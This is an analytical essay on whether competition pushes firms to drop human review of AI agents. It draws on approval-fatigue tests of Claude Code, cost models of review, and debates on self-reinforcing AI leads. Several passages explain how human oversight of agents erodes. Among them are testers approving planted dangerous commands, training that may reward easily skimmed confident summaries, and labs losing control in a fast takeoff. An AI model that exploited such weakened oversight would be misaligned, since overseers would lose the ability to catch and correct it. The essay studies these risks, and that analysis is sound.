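In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. That June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

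Anthropic kept growing despite the restriction. The company said in April that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI together had reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic filed to go public that October.

But Anthropic held back only briefly, and on 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company seven months ahead can wait two months and still be early, but the same delay would do more harm to a company already behind. The decision to hold back also concerned who could use the model, not what the model could do without approval, so it is better evidence about cautious release than about limited autonomy.

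Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department concerned autonomy. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said today's AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons.

At the end of February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors from using a supplier. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the defence department, but said it included similar limits. Anthropic sued the government. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined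 to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

When Anthropic refused, OpenAI replaced it almost at once, as the competitive-pressure claim predicts. But Anthropic survived the loss easily. The full $200 million, even if the department had spent it in a single year, would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in April. The label was a greater danger because it could have driven away other customers who also worked for the military, but that threat came from a government punishing a supplier rather than from a competitor with a better product.

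By the end of the year, Anthropic was working with the same administration on shared safety commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

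If all six companies pay for auditors, none of them falls behind the others, as with American brokers' order checks. But an AI company could withdraw from the accord, whereas brokers must obey their rule. Developers elsewhere, including those in China, haven't made the same commitments. The steps with deadlines also concern how companies check themselves, so the companies could complete them all and still let their agents do more without approval.

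### How oversight fades without a rival

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless, so the company tested whether people were checking them. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

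Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only 6 that auto mode had missed, so using both checks would have stopped 89.6%. Approval by reviewers as inattentive as these added almost no safety beyond what auto mode provided.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company depends on the code. Anthropic also wanted to make auto mode the default, and began doing so in August 2026. Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he worries more about outsiders hiding instructions in the material an agent reads.

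People pay attention when an agent asks them less often and about something larger. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. A firm might therefore keep more real control by asking someone to approve ten plans rather than a thousand separate actions.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. It starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the handover problem that airline pilots face. Two of the three researchers work at Hugging Face.

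Agents add to this problem because they produce plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. At first, the supervisor gets tired and approves requests without checking them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Over time, someone who no longer does the underlying work may lose the skill to recognise mistakes. A new employee who has always used an agent may never develop that skill.

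Tired supervisors could also make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including whether they approve an action. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make problems even harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not measure it.

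The evidence for approval fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, finds that people monitor agents less closely when they are tired or short of time. For long-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of chatbots, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which suggests that some people become better supervisors with practice.

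Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to supervising agents as they learned to judge search results. A search engine only returns pages for a person to evaluate, they argue, while an agent acts and a person has to authorise each step. They accept that better tools would help, but doubt that clearer explanations are enough, since a tired supervisor may not read them. They also reject the claim that better-trained AI will make supervision unnecessary, partly because the training may depend on careless approvals.

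If they are right, a firm can give an agent autonomy without deciding to. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when a bank employee approves everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than it has under the bank's policy. This also makes the usage figures less reassuring, because the person in the loop on a tool call may have reviewed it carefully or approved it out of habit after many others that day.

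Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a firm test its reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They also recommend regular breaks, practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. These measures take time and money, so a firm under pressure from rivals might drop them first, and it could still tell its customers that a person approves every action.

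## Is AI too different for the past to be a guide?

LIFFE had about two years to replace its trading pits after it lost the Bund, and United Airlines flew its 737s with an extra pilot for 13 years. A firm that falls behind in AI may have less time. According to the philosopher Dan Williams in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), many AI researchers expect AI to take over most of the work of building better AI within a few years, surpass people at virtually every mental task soon afterwards, and then change the world far faster than electricity or the internet did.

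If those who think AI is too different from earlier technologies are right, we may learn little from the slow declines and recoveries of past late adopters. But a technology can be new in many ways without making it more dangerous to keep people in charge.

### Human review as the bottleneck

Suppose an AI system takes an hour to do a task and a person then takes an hour to review the result. Dropping the review cuts the time from two hours to one, which doubles output. If the AI needs only six minutes, the task takes 66 minutes with review and 6 without, so dropping the review multiplies output by eleven. A firm that keeps the review produces only about 1.8 times as much as before, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

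Some tasks, such as latency races and missile defence, leave no time for review. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) adds the example of a driverless car, which has to avoid an accident without consulting anyone.

Most office work can wait an hour, though, and a firm can hire more reviewers if it has more work to check. Whether review is worthwhile then depends on whether it saves more money than it costs. In an invented but plausible case, review costs $100 a task, the AI makes an error in 1% of tasks, each error costs $20,000, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Review then prevents an average loss of 1% × 80% × $20,000, or $160 a task, so a firm that skips it ends up $60 a task worse off. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, review prevents an average loss of only $80, and the firm saves $20 a task by dropping it.

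These calculations assume that the firm pays for all the damage. If it pays only a quarter and the rest falls on customers or strangers, a review that prevents $160 of losses saves the firm $40.

| Error rate | Share of losses the firm pays | Firm's cost per task with review | Firm's cost per task without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | $150 | $210 |
| 0.5% | All | $130 | $110 |
| 1% | A quarter | $120 | $60 |
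| 0.5% | A quarter | $115 | $35 |

When firms pay for all the damage they cause and the error rate is 1%, a careful firm can undercut a rival that works eleven times as fast. When they pay for only a quarter of the damage, the careful firm's costs are at least double its rival's, and it will probably lose customers or drop the review. A court that made firms pay for all the damage would reverse this at the higher error rate, but it would have less effect on very large accidents, because a firm worth $10 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage.

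The case for review therefore weakens as AI becomes more reliable, even if it gets no faster. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors say that reliability has improved more slowly than other abilities, and they want developers to measure it separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Narayanan also thinks that where agents succeed depends largely on how much harm their errors do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, he said that tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop, because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase.

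Firms may also respond to better AI by giving it larger tasks. If the error rate halves but each error costs twice as much, review is still worth $160. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that errors can also become more expensive because agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake spreads before anyone notices.

The quality of review matters just as much. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If reviewers did as badly here, review would be worth about $27 a task, and a firm would be right to stop paying $100 for it even without competitors.

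Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a firm doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. Passi and Singh, who studied a computational biology laboratory, also describe steering an agent as it works.

Suppose one task in ten accounts for 90% of the expected losses. If the firm reviews only those tasks, it spends an average of $10 per task on review and prevents an average of $144 in losses. The average task takes 12 minutes, so a rival with no review is twice as fast, compared with eleven times as fast if the firm reviewed every task. This works only if the firm can tell in advance which tasks are dangerous, because a request that looks ordinary but leads to a disaster would get no review.

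### When a lead grows by itself

Late adopters of earlier automation usually survived by copying the leader. Copying becomes harder if the leader's AI helps build better AI, because the leader may then advance faster than others can copy it.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models this possibility for RAND, an American research organisation. He imagines two economies, a leader and a follower, at a time when AI can do any work a person can. The leader starts with better AI, uses it more widely and has more computing hardware. In the simplest version, where hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe what happens next:

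dx/dt = −a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x − b·z

Here x is the gap in the quality of the two economies' AI and z is the gap in how widely they use it. Both are logarithms, so an x of 0.7 means the leader's AI is about twice as good. The follower closes these gaps by copying and catching up, at rates a and b. Wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI at rate β, and better AI encourages wider use at rate ρ.

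If a and b are positive, the gaps close when a × b is greater than β × ρ and grow when it is smaller. For example, if a and b are both 0.2, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year when β and ρ are both 0.1, but grow by about 10% a year when β and ρ are both 0.3, even though the follower copies equally fast in both cases. If better AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, a becomes negative, because a larger lead in quality then makes the lead grow faster.

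Limited hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use its AI more widely and learn more from it. Sytsma therefore finds that a lead can become permanent even if AI never speeds up its own development.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The conditions for the follower to catch up held in about 21% of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those cases included self-reinforcing AI research. He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. A moderately strong campaign to restrict the leader's computing power and slow its progress prevented the 100-fold gap in 6% of the cases with self-reinforcing research and 68% of the cases without it.

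Sytsma's simulations show how a lead could become permanent, but these percentages don't measure how likely that is, because they depend heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so his assumptions made AI research reinforce itself in about five-eighths of the simulations. He had no data for β and ρ and drew both from 0 to 1, which gives an average product of 0.25. When AI research doesn't reinforce itself, a × b is at most about 0.11 in his ranges.

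They also say little about autonomy. Sytsma assumes that AI systems work reliably and that nobody loses control of them, so in his model dropping its checks can't harm a country. He measures how widely each economy uses AI, not whether people approve its actions. He also compares whole economies, whereas a furniture company that is behind in AI can usually buy the leader's model, much as Uber offers Waymo's cars.

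Researchers disagree about whether advances in AI are already speeding up AI research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the debate. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam replies that AI can automate only short parts of the research process, and that each further advance takes more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, where AI improved extremely fast because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times.

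AI widens a leading company's lead only if it speeds up that company's research more than the follower's, for instance because the leader keeps its best model for its own staff. If AI instead doubles the speed of both, a follower that was six months of research behind needs only three months to reach the point where the leader is today.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that countries that fall behind in a technology can usually catch up. Electricity, cars and computers made some inventors rich but barely changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them had no slightly worse version to use instead. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind would still have AI that was only somewhat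 worse.

He made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. He doubted this would happen, because computing power limits progress, but he was writing before GPT-5. He added that developers would have no time to find and fix faults during such a takeoff, so the winner would probably lose control of its own AI. Dropping checks to gain a lead would therefore be most dangerous in the situation where a lead matters most.

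In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that American companies had a large lead with their closed models in December 2026. To tell whether that lead is growing, we would need to know whether followers are taking longer to match each new model.

### A technology for almost every task

Many late adopters survived because the new technology didn't affect all of their business. LIFFE still had its interest-rate futures, and a Spanish shoemaker without robots competed mainly with others that had none. If AI can do nearly every kind of work, including management, a firm that adopts it late may have no unaffected business to fall back on.

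In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes a possible future in which companies have human chief executives "on paper" but have to let AI make all the decisions because every other company does. Narayanan replies that we are definitely heading for that world, but gradually, over decades, and he isn't sure that it is a safety risk. He compares AI to the internet, which no company could sensibly do without today. As AI takes over some tasks, he expects people's jobs to shift towards the tasks it can't yet do.

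The internet is a good comparison for adopting AI but a poor one for giving it autonomy. A shop that sells online still decides what to stock and how much to charge, and Cotra asks what happens when the shop no longer makes those decisions.

Radiology has so far developed as Narayanan would expect. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. But this is one hospital, and growing demand for scans could explain the hiring. The hiring also doesn't show that a radiologist's approval still improves the AI's answer.

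After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which a person and a computer played as a team. He argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computers, but according to the essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had stopped helping by around 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can do little better than defer to the machine in chess, which they attribute to its speed. They argue that in many other areas, events are partly random and people already predict them about as well as possible. The essay replies that speed was not the obstacle in predicting protein shapes, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Nobody knew beforehand how much the predictions could improve, and the same may be true of business decisions.

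Unlike chess, however, running a company has no agreed definition of winning. Its owners may want to decide for themselves whether to close a factory or enter a new country, even if an AI system predicts the profits better. That would be a reason to keep people in charge of a few large decisions, but not of thousands of small ones.

Narayanan also doubts that AI could be generally good at running a company, because success means beating other companies, which could all use the same AI. He may be right that no company would gain a lasting advantage, but a company that refused to use AI could still fall behind the others.

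Late adopters may also catch up more easily when the technology is general-purpose. A carmaker in the 1980s needed different machines for welding, painting and assembly, while a firm today can use one AI model for its accounts, software and customer service. The firm would still have to reorganise its work around the model, and GM took more than twenty years to reorganise around Toyota's methods.

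Some customers may prefer work done by people. Imas expects a growing share of spending to go on things whose value depends on who made them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* offers less hope that this preference will last, because tastes change. For example, television and film now earn at least 20 times as much as theatre.

### Faster than institutions can adapt

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

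The survey was one of many forecasts that proved too slow, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

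Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is at the other extreme, with AI going from automating all programming to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, calculated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

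AI capabilities have grown faster than almost anyone expected. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Narayanan's explanation is that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. An agent has to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences and people don't want to be test subjects. Cotra thinks AI companies may avoid this limit by training their systems on simulations and the companies' own work. In that case, AI would mostly speed up AI research at first, and its effects on everyone else would come late and suddenly. Economic figures up to 2026 can't settle the disagreement, because both Narayanan and Cotra would expect the wider economy to have changed little by now.

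The two also discussed what would change Narayanan's mind. He said it would be very strong evidence against his view if AI companies rapidly let AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. AI has since come to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work, which is part of what Cotra described, but people there still make the decisions that are hard to reverse.

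Narayanan also said he would worry if AI began to help attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity, where he thought we were "in a pretty good place". That assessment now looks too confident. AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. That December, after AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, the US government and eight large technology companies called for a rapid switch to newer methods. These events don't prove that attackers have gained more than defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

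His doubts about reliability have held up better. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. But at that length an agent still fails one time in five, far above the 0.625% error rate at which review became worth its cost in the earlier example. Firms therefore still have good reason to check agents' longest tasks, however quickly those tasks are getting longer.

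Rapid progress is a bigger problem for regulators. Todd expected AI to handle six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, which would mean task length had doubled in about eight months. If that pace continued, agents could do tasks eight times as long by the time a rule that took two years to write came into force. A rule that makes firms pay for the harm they cause would go out of date more slowly than a list of permitted tasks.

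### Which comparisons are fair?

People who compare AI to electricity, social media or nuclear weapons usually reach the conclusion they wanted. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, calls this "reference class tennis". It argues for including awkward historical cases, because nobody can test a theory that rules out every exception. The surviving evidence is already incomplete. In the second century, builders near modern Peshawar put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, but lightning burned them down, and histories based on stone ruins leave them out. Business surveys similarly leave out firms that went bankrupt.

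Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting a technology rather than the technology itself, so AI could spread slowly and still change human life more than any earlier technology. It adds that if we always counted past false alarms against a new prediction of radical change, we could never expect any change larger than those we have already seen.

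This is a good objection to predicting AI's final effects from its slow start, but it matters less to a firm deciding whether to keep human approval next year. That firm needs to know how quickly its rivals are gaining and whether it can copy them, and the speed of adoption is relevant to both. It can learn from LIFFE by asking whether all its customers would leave once a rival became slightly cheaper, which doesn't require deciding whether AI resembles a futures exchange.

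### What the differences add to the competitive-pressure claim

The claim holds only if autonomy improves performance, the performance gap decides who survives, laggards can't catch up, and nobody changes the payoffs. The review bottleneck makes the first condition more likely, and it is the only one of the four arguments that is mainly about autonomy rather than adoption. It could also make the gap decisive where review accounts for most of a task's cost and the firm doesn't pay for its errors.

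If AI progress speeds up further progress, catching up would become harder, mainly for AI companies and countries. They would have to drop human checks only if those checks slowed research enough for them to lose the lead. Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for people, but Anthropic can run other agents in the meantime, so the waiting doesn't necessarily slow its research.

AI's breadth makes falling behind more dangerous, because a firm that loses one market has fewer others to turn to. But it doesn't make an unsupervised agent perform better than a supervised one. Rapid progress gives laggards less time to copy the leaders. It also makes it harder for regulators, courts and insurers to change firms' incentives before those firms have dropped their checks on AI systems.

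All four arguments apply most strongly to the companies that build AI. Their agents already work much faster than the people who review them, their products help build the next ones, and few binding rules limit what they do internally. Hugging Face's experience shows that their mistakes can also harm outsiders. A hospital or an airline that buys the same AI has slower work, stricter regulators and more to lose from an error, so it can keep its checks longer, even if the company that sold it the AI has dropped its own checks.
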